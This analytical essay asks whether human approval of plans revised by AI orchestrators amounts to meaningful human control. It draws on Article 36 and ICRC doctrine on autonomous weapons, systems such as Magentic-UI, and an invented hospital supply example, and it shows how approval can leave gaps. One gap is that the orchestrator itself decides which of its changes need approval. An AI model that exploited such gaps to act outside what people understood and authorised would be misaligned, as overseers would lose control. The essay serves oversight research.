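# Meaningful human control, from autonomous weapons to AI systems whose plans a person approves

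## What does a person approve when an AI system revises its plan?

Meaningful human control is enough human control over a system to keep people in charge of, and responsible for, what it does. The phrase comes from diplomacy over autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention once activated. People who build and study ordinary AI software have since borrowed it. In *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, for example, Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) want groups of cooperating AI programs to stay "under meaningful human control". Their first criterion is that authorised people supervise, validate or can override every critical decision.

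Autonomous weapons kill people, while most of the AI systems in question search, order, book and file. But in both settings, a machine proposes an action, a person approves it, and the machine acts. The approval may well amount to control if the person understood the proposal and could have stopped it. If they approved it because a computer recommended it, calling them "in control" mainly assigns blame.

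*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once an AI system carries out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points instead, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the actions are. A plan is an obvious place for such a decision because approving it covers many actions. But a person who accepted the original plan has not accepted later changes to it. The rule called plan approval therefore requires a person to accept a revised plan before the system carries it out.

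### One replanning cycle

In an orchestrated system, a coordinating program called the orchestrator directs several AI models and software tools, known as component services, on one task. The orchestrator writes and revises the plan, and assigns its steps to the component services. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes orchestration as the layer where permissions, approvals and rollback take effect while a system is running, which makes it the natural place to add a human decision.

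A replanning cycle starts with a goal that a person has set. The orchestrator turns the goal into a plan, usually a short list of steps, and assigns each step to a component service. The services look things up, run calculations, send orders and change records, while the orchestrator or a separate monitoring service compares the results with the plan. A failed step, new information or the end of a fixed interval can trigger a revision. The orchestrator then writes a revised plan, and under plan approval that plan waits for the reviewer, the person who accepts, rejects or edits it. If the reviewer accepts the plan, the system goes back to acting.

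Microsoft's researchers have documented a system of this kind in two versions, the earlier one without a human reviewer. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe an orchestrator with four component services: one operates a web browser, one handles files, one writes code and one runs it. Given a task, the orchestrator first lists the known facts, the facts it needs to look up or derive, and some educated guesses. Then it writes a plan in ordinary language. While the plan runs, it keeps a "progress ledger", a running record with answers to five questions:

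- Is the task complete?
- Is the team of services repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which service goes next?
- What instruction should that service get?

Each sign of a loop or a stall adds one to a counter. In the experiments, once the counter passed two, the orchestrator stopped, noted what might have gone wrong, rewrote the plan and had every service clear its working memory before starting again. The cycle can repeat until the task is done or it reaches a limit on time or attempts.

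*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adds a person to this loop. Each step of a Magentic-UI plan has a title, details and the name of the service that will do it. When asked for a spreadsheet of the latest papers on AI that operates computers, the system proposes two steps: the browser service finds the papers, and the coding service turns the results into a file. The user can edit the steps, ask for a different plan (with or without comments) or accept the plan. No step runs before the user accepts. While the steps run, the orchestrator keeps its progress ledger as before. If the ledger shows that a new plan is needed, the system returns to planning and needs the user's approval again.

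Magentic-UI also asks the user to approve some individual actions. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it even if the plan already mentions it. Scrolling down a page is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask the user.

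What the user has approved depends partly on how closely the system has to follow the plan. Fourney and colleagues describe the plan in Magentic-One as closer to a hint, which neither the orchestrator nor the services have to follow exactly. Magentic-UI works through its plan step by step, but the orchestrator still writes the instruction for each round of work after the user has accepted the plan. For example, the user approves finding the latest papers before it is decided which pages the browser service will open and which links it will click.

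The orchestrator, which the user is supposed to be overseeing, also determines which of its own changes of course need the user's approval. When the browser service gets stuck, the orchestrator can send it another instruction under the old plan or write a new plan, and only a new plan goes to the user.

### Plan approval in the products of 2026

Few products ask a person to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 AI agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. An agent here is AI software that takes actions, such as running commands or operating websites, as well as answering. Fifteen of the 21 pause at some point to ask a person for permission, but most of those ask about one command or one call to an outside service at a time. The survey's main commercial example of whole-plan approval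 is Devin, a coding agent whose users review a plan first and the finished code changes later.

The survey probably undercounts plan approval, because it is often an option that users or developers have to switch on. Wang and colleagues list Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, under per-command approval. But the product's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in which Claude Code normally edits nothing until the user accepts a written plan. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building orchestrated systems on the Magentic-One pattern, also offers plan review, but a stalled system replans on its own unless a developer has enabled it.

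Meanwhile, people are approving fewer actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, the default in Claude Code on most paid subscription tiers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) also gives a reason to take plan approval seriously, reporting that users turn down 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action.

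Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found six business platforms whose agents, once deployed, often start on a trigger such as an incoming email and finish the task without any human involvement. Magentic-UI's successor also relies somewhat less on a long plan that the user reads in advance. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, it plans incrementally and pauses for approval at critical points, such as payments and logins.

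A system that needs a person's approval for every revised plan is therefore stricter than most systems on sale. If such approval falls short of meaningful human control, looser arrangements are unlikely to do better unless they add some other safeguard.

### What "approval" leaves open

We learn rather little from knowing that a person approved a plan, because approvals can differ in what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, whether they can change the plan, and what the system may do before it has to ask again.

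Approval screens vary widely in what they show. Wang and colleagues found prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, prompts that show the raw text of a command, previews that mark each change to a file, and abstract plans that leave out detail to be easier to read. Microsoft's framework can send the reviewer the current progress ledger along with the proposed plan, so the person sees what has already happened as well as what comes next. An approval screen can also show limits instead of steps. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, where software picks and runs the experiments. Its approval card lists the samples the agent may use, the objective, the number of injections into the instrument it may make, and the method. The card doesn't list individual experiments because the agent will choose them as results come in.

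The documentation has less about how long a review can take, perhaps because these systems mostly wait for approval. Magentic-UI does not begin until the user accepts the plan, and the laboratory agent can submit nothing until someone clicks Approve. Someone who wants a spreadsheet of papers can leave the plan open over lunch. A continuous operation is harder to pause, because stock runs down and the figures behind the plan go out of date while the reviewer reads. Its operators will want to limit the review time, and that limit helps determine what the reviewer can check.

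Systems also differ in how a reviewer can respond to a plan. A Magentic-UI user can rewrite a step. In Microsoft's framework, the reviewer either approves the plan or sends comments, which prompt the orchestrator to write another plan for review. The laboratory agent's card has two buttons, Approve and Deny, although the agent can revise a plan after a denial and ask again. A reviewer who objects to one step out of eight can fix it if the system allows editing. If they can only approve or deny, they must either accept a step they think is wrong or hold up seven that they think are right, and when time is short, accepting the step will often seem less bad. Small design choices can also favor approval. In the sample code that Microsoft gives developers as a starting point for plan review, pressing Enter without typing anything counts as approval, while an objection has to be written out. Developers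 can change this.

The last variable, what the system may do before the next review, probably matters most, and an approval screen can easily hide it. In the self-driving laboratory, one click approves a whole campaign of experiments. The agent then runs without further sign-off, while software checks each submission against the limits the person approved. In Claude Code, the option a user chooses to accept a plan also sets how freely the agent acts afterwards, so two people can accept the same plan and authorise very different things. One option hands the following actions to the automated check, while another leaves the user to review every edit. Either way, accepting the plan ends plan mode, and a user who wants to review another plan has to switch back into it.

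### A hospital group's medicine supply

In this invented example, a hospital group uses an orchestrated system to keep its hospitals stocked with medicines. The system consists of a planner, which is the orchestrator, and four component services. A demand forecaster estimates how much of each medicine each hospital will need. An ordering service buys from suppliers, and a transfer service moves stock between hospitals. A monitor tracks stock levels and deliveries and reports failed steps.

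The system revises its plan on a fixed schedule, every two hours, day and night, so it makes 12 plans a day. Each plan leads to about 60 actions, mostly orders and transfers, spread evenly over the two hours. That is about one action every two minutes, or about 720 a day.

A person must approve every revised plan. Reviewers work in shifts, and the one on duty sees an eight-step summary of the plan and has six minutes to accept, reject or edit it. Once they accept, the system carries out the plan without asking anyone again until the next revision. The reviewers in this example are attentive, know the work and read all eight steps every time; how well real people review is a separate question.

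| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Plans to review per day | 12 |
| Actions per plan | about 60 |
| Steps in the summary | 8 |
| Actions per summary step, on average | 7.5 |
| Review time per plan | 6 minutes |
| Review time per step | 45 seconds |
| Review time per action, if the reviewer could see them all | 6 seconds |

In 45 seconds a reviewer can read a step and consider whether it makes sense, but six seconds is hardly enough to look up one stock figure. The summary helps, because a list of 60 orders and transfers would be nearly unreadable in the time available, but it also determines what the reviewer can have an opinion about.

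In the cycle that begins at two in the morning, the monitor reports that a delivery of an antibiotic to one hospital is late, and the forecaster raises its estimate of what that hospital will need before the day shift. The planner revises the plan, and step three of the summary is "Cover the antibiotic shortfall from stock elsewhere in the group." The reviewer checks it against what she knows of the hospital, finds it sensible and accepts the plan with a minute left. Over the next two hours, the transfer service takes 40 packs from one hospital and 15 from another, and the ordering service cancels the late delivery and places a larger order with a second supplier. All of these actions fall under step three, but the summary did not include the two hospitals that gave up stock, how much they had left, or the cancelled order.

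## What does Article 36 ask for, and does approving each plan supply it?

The reviewer in the hospital example read all eight steps, understood them and could have refused. Whether she had meaningful human control depends on what the phrase requires. The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase and has explained in some detail what it means by it. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded the group in Britain in 2011, according to UIA's *Article 36*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations. They named it after article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal to use. The Protocol, adopted in 1977, is one of the main treaties of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

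The group's full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Moyes explained it in Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper for diplomats at a meeting of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states discuss autonomous weapons. For the same meeting, he and Heather Roff, a research fellow at Oxford, wrote a longer paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

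Both papers start from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject a machine applying force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. So there must be some substantive human control, and "meaningful" is the group's word for that threshold. Critics complain that the word is vague. Moyes more or less agrees, but he points out that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states settled what the control consists of.

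A person can press an Approve button as easily as a fire button, so the premise about button-pressing applies directly to plan approval. The hospital reviewer passes this test because she thought about step three before accepting it, though she was aware only of the shortage and the general remedy.

### Why each attack needs its own judgement

The legal argument begins with the lawyer Marco Sassòli's statement, quoted by Moyes, that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law." A weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle runs a process, so the commander who expects that process to run has to judge whether the attack is legal.

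The Protocol attaches that judgement to attacks. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the target, choose the means, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. The target must be a specific military objective that offers an advantage in the circumstances at the time. Since those circumstances change, Article 36 infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement and some means of acting on it. Armies distinguish the tactical level, where individual attacks happen, from the operational and strategic levels above it. Roff and Moyes argue that a commander at either higher level cannot supply the control that an attack requires.

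The argument applies even if a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly. Moyes would still regard programming the legal judgement into it as giving up the case-by-case decisions that the law requires people to make.

Several governments dispute the inference. In talks among government experts in May 2025, the United States denied that any treaty or customary rule requires human control as such, and Australia called control a means of complying with the law rather than a separate requirement, according to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025). One can accept that legal duties fall on people and still think a commander fulfils them by launching a well-tested weapon within sensible limits. The group's own position is closer to this than it sounds. Moyes wrote in 2016 that existing law was not a sufficient basis for managing autonomous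 weapons, and the group wants states to adopt a new rule. His argument supports adopting that rule better than it shows that the law already contains it.

The main reason for wanting a rule is that "an attack" can be read broadly. One attack may involve several uses of force against several targets, so judging each attack does not require judging each shot. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* calls this definition clear and concise, though not the end of the inquiry. The definition sets no maximum size. If a weapon can search a wide region for a day, its users will find it convenient to call the whole day's work one attack and make one judgement at the start. They could then approve a large operation for its overall results even though some actions within it would be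 illegal if judged separately.

### Why area and duration matter

Moyes argues that commanders have less control over attacks that cover more area or last longer, because the effects are harder to predict. How well a commander can predict a weapon's effects depends partly on the weapon and partly on its surroundings. Over a larger area, the commander knows less about each place the weapon might strike. Over a longer time, people and vehicles come and go, and the commander's own aims may change. The comparison holds only for surroundings of equal complexity, since a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a few streets.

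A supply plan also has an area (the hospitals and medicines it affects) and a duration (two hours in the example). Because the 60 actions are evenly spread, the average action happens an hour after the reviewer accepts the plan. A transfer sent at 3:50 relies on a judgement she made just after 2:00. If the hospital giving up stock admits several patients with infections at 3:00, its antibiotics are no longer spare. The monitor may record the change, but no person has considered it.

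### Testing approval against the four elements

Article 36 divides human control into four "key elements": predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Roff and Moyes set these out for technology in general before applying them to weapons, so the elements carry over to a supply system more easily than the law on attacks does. Whether a doctrine made for weapons belongs there at all is a separate question. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turns the elements into questions for officials who review new weapons, and most of the questions need only small changes to fit plan approval.

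A predictable technology responds in ways people can expect, a reliable one seldom fails and fails safely when it does, and a transparent one makes sense to its users. Approval does very little for predictability or reliability. If the demand forecaster is wrong one time in ten, it will be wrong just as often when someone reviews its plans, and the reviewer can catch only the errors that show up in her eight-line summary. Approval gives the system one way to fail safely, since a plan that nobody accepts does not run, but stopping all of a hospital group's orders overnight could leave a ward short.

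Approval helps more with transparency. Roff and Moyes want operators to be able to understand a system's goals, subgoals and constraints, and to question it about its reasoning. They also want designers to think of the practical user, not "an ideal user in a lab". Plan approval makes the orchestrator write out its subgoals in ordinary language before acting on them. But "Cover the antibiotic shortfall from stock elsewhere in the group" is only a subgoal, and the reviewer cannot see how the transfer service decides which hospital has stock to spare. Approval therefore supplies part of the transparency, but it does not make the rest of the technology easier to understand.

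Diplomats have wavered on whether to require these properties. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected in January that a draft text had dropped the words "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", which it considered essential to meaningful control. By August a similar requirement was back, according to a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026).

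The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. Information about the outcome covers side effects the commander wants to avoid. For the technology, Article 36 stresses the "target profile", the kinds of object the weapon will identify as targets, whether or not the commander intended them. Moyes accepts that this information may come from many people and machines, as long as it comes together somewhere in an informed judgement. In an orchestrated system with plan approval, that has to happen on the approval screen.

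The reviewer's screen showed her the aim of step three, but nothing about side effects such as leaving another hospital short. The nearest thing to a target profile is the transfer service's test for spare stock. Suppose the service treats anything beyond three days' supply as spare, while the reviewer assumes it leaves a week's. However carefully she read, she has then approved something different from what will happen. She also lacked most of the context. In 2017 the group asked whether a commander can know enough about when and where the weapon might apply force. The reviewer would similarly need to know the names of the two hospitals and how much each had left. Approval meets this element for the aim, but mostly not for the technology and the context. A fuller summary would narrow the gap, but the reviewer has only 45 seconds for each step.

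Of Article 36's requirements, plan approval best meets the one for timely judgement. Someone has to choose to activate the technology while the information behind the choice is still good, and a reviewer who accepts a new plan every two hours makes that choice 12 times a day.

The same element requires a chance to intervene afterwards, which approval alone does not supply. Article 36 asks how long the system will run, how many times it may apply force, what it reports back, and whether the commander can switch it off or change its instructions. In the hospital example, the system runs for two hours, takes about 60 actions, and reports nothing until the next review, and the reviewer cannot switch it off or change its instructions. If she learns at twenty past two that one of the hospitals giving up antibiotics is running low, the approval rule gives her no way to stop the transfer.

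The hospital group could add a stop button, but its value would depend on how much time the reviewer had to use it, as Human Rights Watch said of kill switches at the 2025 talks that Varella reported on. She would have hours to stop a van that leaves at dawn, but almost no time to stop an order that the supplier processes at once. Where a system works faster than people can, Roff and Moyes accept intervention by "another system, process, or human", and they say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic rule that blocks transfers from any hospital below a minimum stock level would therefore count as intervention. This is a generous reading of human control, since a person may have done no more than set the minimum months earlier.

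Approval supports accountability by leaving a record of who accepted which plan and when. Article 36 expects an investigation to start with the decision to activate the system, but it may not end there, because the technology or the information may be at fault. Article 36 also wants the people who build and maintain the system, and those who supply its information, to be accountable. Roff and Moyes add that responsibility should be assigned fairly, and that it should be possible to identify those who failed to act.

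If a ward runs out of antibiotics after its hospital gave up 40 packs, the record leads to the reviewer. A fair inquiry would then turn to whoever set the test for spare stock and whoever decided that the summary need not name hospitals. Plan approval identifies neither of them, so the inquiry might stop at the reviewer. Roff and Moyes mention a legal doctrine under which a commander who lacks effective control over subordinates is not responsible for negligently failing to prevent their crimes. By the same reasoning, the reviewer's signature is poor grounds for blaming her for transfers she could not see. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, a briefing for talks in March 2025, goes further and describes accountability as something that meaningful control ensures. If so, approval meets the accountability element only in part, and better records alone would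 not fill the gap. Philosophers have set stricter conditions on who can answer for an outcome.

### When the system has several parts

An orchestrated system has no single machine to inspect, and Article 36 has increasingly made the same point about weapons. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) argued that rules should cover "systems" or "processes" instead of objects. Its example is an armed drone, which is not an autonomous weapon when a human operator chooses a specific target. The same drone becomes part of an autonomous weapon if it takes its instructions from a separate computer and sensors, because people then relate differently to the decision.

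The 2025 briefing applied this to the draft text under discussion in the CCW. The draft defined an autonomous weapon as "an integrated combination" of weapons and other components, and Article 36 warned that this could imply a single physical unit. Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) shows that the phrase was still there in September 2025. The December version, *Rolling text* (2025) by the CCW's group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), has "functionally integrated combination", which can cover components in different places if they work together.

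The hospital's transfer service is an ordinary tool when a pharmacist asks it to move 40 packs. When the planner requests the same transfer based on a forecast, no person has chosen which hospital loses stock. Someone could inspect the forecaster, the planner and the transfer service separately and find nothing wrong with any of them. This is why Article 36 wanted officials to review a whole weapon system whenever its parts are combined in a new way, and again after changes to its sensors or software.

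Plan approval includes no such review. Suppose the hospital group replaces its forecaster on a Tuesday. On Wednesday the reviewer gets an eight-step summary that looks just like Monday's, even though the system behind it needs a new review under the group's standard. She learned when to trust the plans by working with the old forecaster, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to be more careful.

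The 2024 submission would require users to evaluate the context, to limit how long and over what area the system runs, and to understand the system, including what would trigger it to apply force. The duty to understand matters most to Article 36, which said in both *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) and the 2025 briefing that the draft left out users' understanding. The December 2025 draft partly addresses this by recommending that states use testing, training and guidance to make sure people understand what these weapons can and cannot do. A reviewer would need training on the component services to meet the equivalent standard, because she will not learn how they work from the plan.

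### How large can one plan be?

One approval in the hospital example covers about 60 actions, which Article 36's reasoning could allow. The group accepts that missile-defence systems such as Iron Dome, which fire at incoming rockets without a person choosing each one, can be under meaningful human control. It says users of these systems understand what triggers them and can control where and for how long they operate. So a person does not have to approve every action, as long as the actions stay within limits the person understands.

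The two transfers, the cancellation and the new order under step three look rather like one attack with several targets, because they involve one medicine and one shortage and happen within the same two hours. The whole plan, with eight steps across many medicines and hospitals, is more like an operation.

Now suppose the hospital group finds overnight reviews burdensome and moves to one review a day. The system still takes 720 actions a day, and the summary still has eight steps.

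| | Review every 2 hours | Review once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per day | 12 | 1 |
| Actions per approval | about 60 | about 720 |
| Actions per summary step, on average | 7.5 | 90 |
| Average time from approval to action | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Review time per action, if a review stays at 6 minutes | 6 seconds | half a second |

The hospital group can still truthfully say that a human approves every plan. It could give the daily reviewer 72 minutes, as long as the 12 shorter reviews took in total, to restore the six seconds per action, but she would still be judging actions that happen, on average, 12 hours later.

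Deliveries will also fail during those 24 hours, and the system will have to respond. If the operators treat its responses as carrying out the daily plan, none of them needs approval. The meaning of "plan" can broaden to cover more actions, as the meaning of "attack" can. Where the orchestrator determines what counts as a new plan, as in Magentic-UI, the meaning can broaden without any person choosing it.

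The law of armed conflict limits how much can count as one attack in a few ways. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol treats an attack as a specific operation "limited in time and place", in the words of a war crimes judgment collected by the Case Matrix Network. The law also bans bombarding several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one, according to the ICRC's *Indiscriminate attacks*. But some states assess military advantage more broadly. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack "considered as a whole", according to the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. If more is counted as part of one attack, its overall advantage can appear to justify more harm.

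The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS is more practical. It would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake on its own. The draft is not law, and states left their November 2026 review conference without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The draft is still a decent model for limiting a plan. The hospital group could make each approval lapse after two hours or 60 actions, whichever comes first, and confine it to named medicines and named hospitals. With the cap on actions, a move to daily review could no longer raise the number of actions between reviews from 60 to 720 unnoticed. The group would also need to limit quantities, because a single order can buy a year's supply.

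The ban on lumping targets together also suggests that a plan should show shortages at separate hospitals as separate steps. The draft would prevent a weapon from "significantly" changing its mission parameters without human intervention. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that some observers worried about that qualifier. In an orchestrated system, the worry is that the orchestrator will judge what is significant. It would be safer for people to list in advance the changes that always need a new approval, such as taking stock from a hospital that the plan does not name or cancelling an order.

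Smaller plans are not always better. Hourly plans would halve the average delay between approval and action to 30 minutes, but double the review time to 144 minutes a day. Approving all 720 actions one at a time, at 45 seconds each, would take nine hours a day, with a new request every two minutes, day and night. The reviewer would also find it harder to see how the actions fit together. At the May 2025 talks that Varella reported on, the Interagency Institute warned that control is only meaningful when the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits.

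Moyes asks how spread out a group of enemy vehicles can become before a commander no longer knows enough to judge an attack on it. Article 36 gives no number, and he concedes that neither the law nor his four elements settle the question. But his reasoning suggests a rough test for a plan. When the reviewer accepts it, she should be able to foresee what its last action might do and to whom. The plan from two in the morning fails this test because she could not have named either of the hospitals that gave up stock.

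## What limits does the ICRC ask for, and can approval replace them?

A reviewer can foresee what the last action in a plan might do only if the plan leaves few possibilities open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants treaty rules that would narrow what an autonomous weapon might do. The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that aids people affected by war and promotes the law of armed conflict, attends the CCW talks as an observer. Governments listen to its reading of the law but don't have to accept it.

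The ICRC (2021) set out its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021, when it urged states to agree on limits soon because the technology was developing so fast. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In an August leaflet for governments, the ICRC (2026) explained that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". It would allow the rest, but restrict what they may target, how long and over what area they operate, how many strikes they make and in what situations armies use them. A person would also have to supervise them effectively and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

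The ICRC cares less than Article 36 about the phrase "human control". In a March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wrote that the principle of human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty does not list it as a requirement. The ICRC tries to secure that control mainly by restricting what the weapon can do.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

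The ICRC sets out its legal reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025. Like Article 36, the ICRC starts from the point that people have to judge whether an attack is lawful in its particular circumstances, which can change quickly. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is carrying them. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders can become protected from attack within seconds.

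Users of an autonomous weapon will find it hard to make such judgements, because they do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will hurt. A person must still make the judgement, and no person takes part in selecting targets once the weapon is active. The ICRC concludes that users have to make the judgement at activation. It must cover every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time.

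The ICRC counts a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, and it considers that attack to have begun when someone activated the weapon. This definition makes it harder to treat many strikes as one attack, though the ICRC admits that views differ on it. The ICRC also lets a commander weigh the military advantage of related strikes together, such as strikes on several radars in one air-defence system. But a user who calls a whole day's strikes one attack still has to judge all of them.

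By that standard, the hospital reviewer would have to be satisfied with every transfer that step three could lead to, not just the two that happened. If the group has 11 hospitals and the transfer service may take stock from any one or two of the ten that are not short, there are 55 possible choices of donor (ten single hospitals and 45 pairs), before she considers quantities or times. She has 45 seconds for the step. If the service may draw only on three named hospitals, the choices fall to six. The ICRC similarly argues that a person can assess all of a weapon's possible strikes only if "strict constraints" on the weapon and its surroundings limit the number of outcomes.

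### Limits that apply all the time

A person gives approval at particular moments, such as two o'clock and again at four, but most of the limits the ICRC asks for apply before anyone activates the weapon or for the whole time it operates.

The ban on unpredictable weapons comes first, because no later decision by a user can make up for a weapon that nobody understands. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. It is especially doubtful about weapons that keep learning after an attack begins, and about complex swarms, whose combined behavior a commander may be able to predict only in terms of probability. An orchestrated system has a milder form of the swarm problem, because its component services act on one another's results. If the forecaster, the planner and the transfer service sometimes combine to drain one hospital's stock, a reviewer's approval does not make that easier to predict.

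The ban on targeting people would also apply no matter who had approved the attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, proposes to outlaw autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one picking up a rifle to fire. A commander who approved the attack an hour earlier cannot have known which the soldier would do. A supply system applies no force, so the ban has no direct counterpart there. Still, some of its decisions depend on things nobody can know in advance, such as which of two wards can better manage without a drug tonight. The same reasoning suggests keeping those decisions out of the plan and leaving them to a clinician.

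For the weapons that remain legal, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These are likely to be lawful targets both when the user activates the weapon and when it strikes. A hotel or a bridge can become a lawful target through its use or location, and can stop being one before the strike. In the hospital example, a ward's "spare" antibiotics are more like the hotel, because they are spare only until enough patients arrive. Stock that a central warehouse holds for redistribution is spare by design. A rule modelled on the ICRC's would let the transfer service draw freely on the warehouse but require a person to release ward stock, whereas plan approval does not distinguish between the two.

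Each plan lasts only two hours because of the timetable, not because a person approved it. In Magentic-UI, which has no such timetable, an accepted plan runs until the task is finished or the orchestrator decides it needs a new one. Approval doesn't limit area either, since "elsewhere in the group" includes every hospital, and it doesn't limit scale. A plan usually has sixty actions, but if the forecaster doubled all its estimates by mistake, the same eight steps might lead to far more orders, or far larger ones.

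Weapons treaties have for decades used fixed limits like these, which apply whether or not the soldier using the weapon is paying attention. The ICRC points to the 1996 rules on landmines, which include measures to limit how long mines stay active. It also cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter smaller explosives unless they carry fewer than ten of them and meet other conditions.

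A reviewer who can edit the plan could write limits into it, for example by changing step three to "Take no more than 30 packs each from hospitals B, D and F." Approval is therefore useful as an opportunity to set limits. But she would have to do this for eight steps, 12 times a day, and the services would have to follow the limits. In Magentic-One the plan is only a hint to the services, so a limit written there might be only a hint too. The self-driving laboratory has a better arrangement, in which the approval card states the limits and separate software checks every submission against them.

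The ICRC's limit on situations would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The ICRC reports that armies already use most of these weapons that way or put up barriers to keep civilians out. The risk also varies by situation for a hospital supply system. If it sends too few bandages to a ward, someone can usually correct the mistake before a patient suffers, but a drug shortage in intensive care leaves less time. The hospital group could let the system act alone only in the safer cases and suspend it during an outbreak. A reviewer can reject a plan when she knows that the situation has become dangerous, but if a major road accident fills one hospital's emergency department at half past two, she has already accepted the plan.

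### Twenty minutes after approval

Approval is least able to replace supervision and deactivation. In the cycle that begins at 2:00 a.m., the system carries out the 60 actions in the accepted plan, one every two minutes. At 2:20, a pharmacist notices that the monitor's stock figures, on which all 60 actions depend, have been frozen since midnight. The system has taken ten actions by then, and it will have taken the other 50 by the next review at 4:00. At that review, the reviewer can reject the next plan or accept one that sends the packs back, but only a stop control can prevent the 50 actions from happening.

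If someone notices an error *t* minutes into the two-hour cycle and needs *d* minutes to stop the system, the stop prevents 60 − (*t* + *d*)/2 actions. An immediate stop at 2:20 prevents 50 actions. If the pharmacist first spends ten minutes finding someone with the authority to stop the system, the stop prevents 45. Approval alone, with no way to stop the system, prevents none, however early someone notices the error.

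More frequent reviews would reduce the harm. If the person reviewed a plan of 30 actions every hour, 20 actions would remain at 2:20 instead of 50, though the next review would still come too late to stop any of them. Reducing that number to two or three would require a new plan every few minutes, but each review takes six minutes.

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check an attack beforehand, and also to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it if they learn that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers from this second, continuing duty that instructions given in advance are never sufficient precautions on their own. It therefore wants weapons designed so that the user can monitor events, step in and deactivate the weapon in time. It does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to intervene. If another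 weapon would have left time for a person to step in and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

An approved plan is an instruction given in advance. The inference does not bind hospitals, but its practical point still applies to them, because what the pharmacist learns at 2:20 is useful only if somebody can act on it before 4:00.

A stop control also works only if someone notices that something is wrong. The reviewer spends six minutes of every 120 on the plan, or 5% of her shift, and the system reports nothing to her in between. In this case a pharmacist happened to be looking. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use today have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. So a ship's automatic gun may get more continuous human attention than a supply system whose every plan needs approval, though the gun's operator may have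 only seconds to act.

Stopping everything could delay urgent deliveries, if any are among the 50 remaining actions. With the stock figures frozen, it is probably right to stop them all and have staff order the most urgent items by hand. If only one hospital's figures were wrong, it would be better to suspend the steps that affect that hospital and let the others continue. The legal phrase "cancel or suspend" allows both. The stop must also reach the component services, because if it halts only the planner, the ordering service may keep processing the orders it already has.

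The ICRC says that a weapon its user cannot deactivate in time should have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that makes it harmless once it no longer serves its purpose. A 1907 convention already required some naval mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them. For an AI system's plan, the equivalent is an approval that lapses automatically when the information behind it is no longer reliable. If the hospital group had a rule that suspended any plan whose stock figures were more than an hour old, the system would have stopped before its first action, without waiting for a pharmacist to notice.

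### Is plan approval more like taking advice or activating a weapon?

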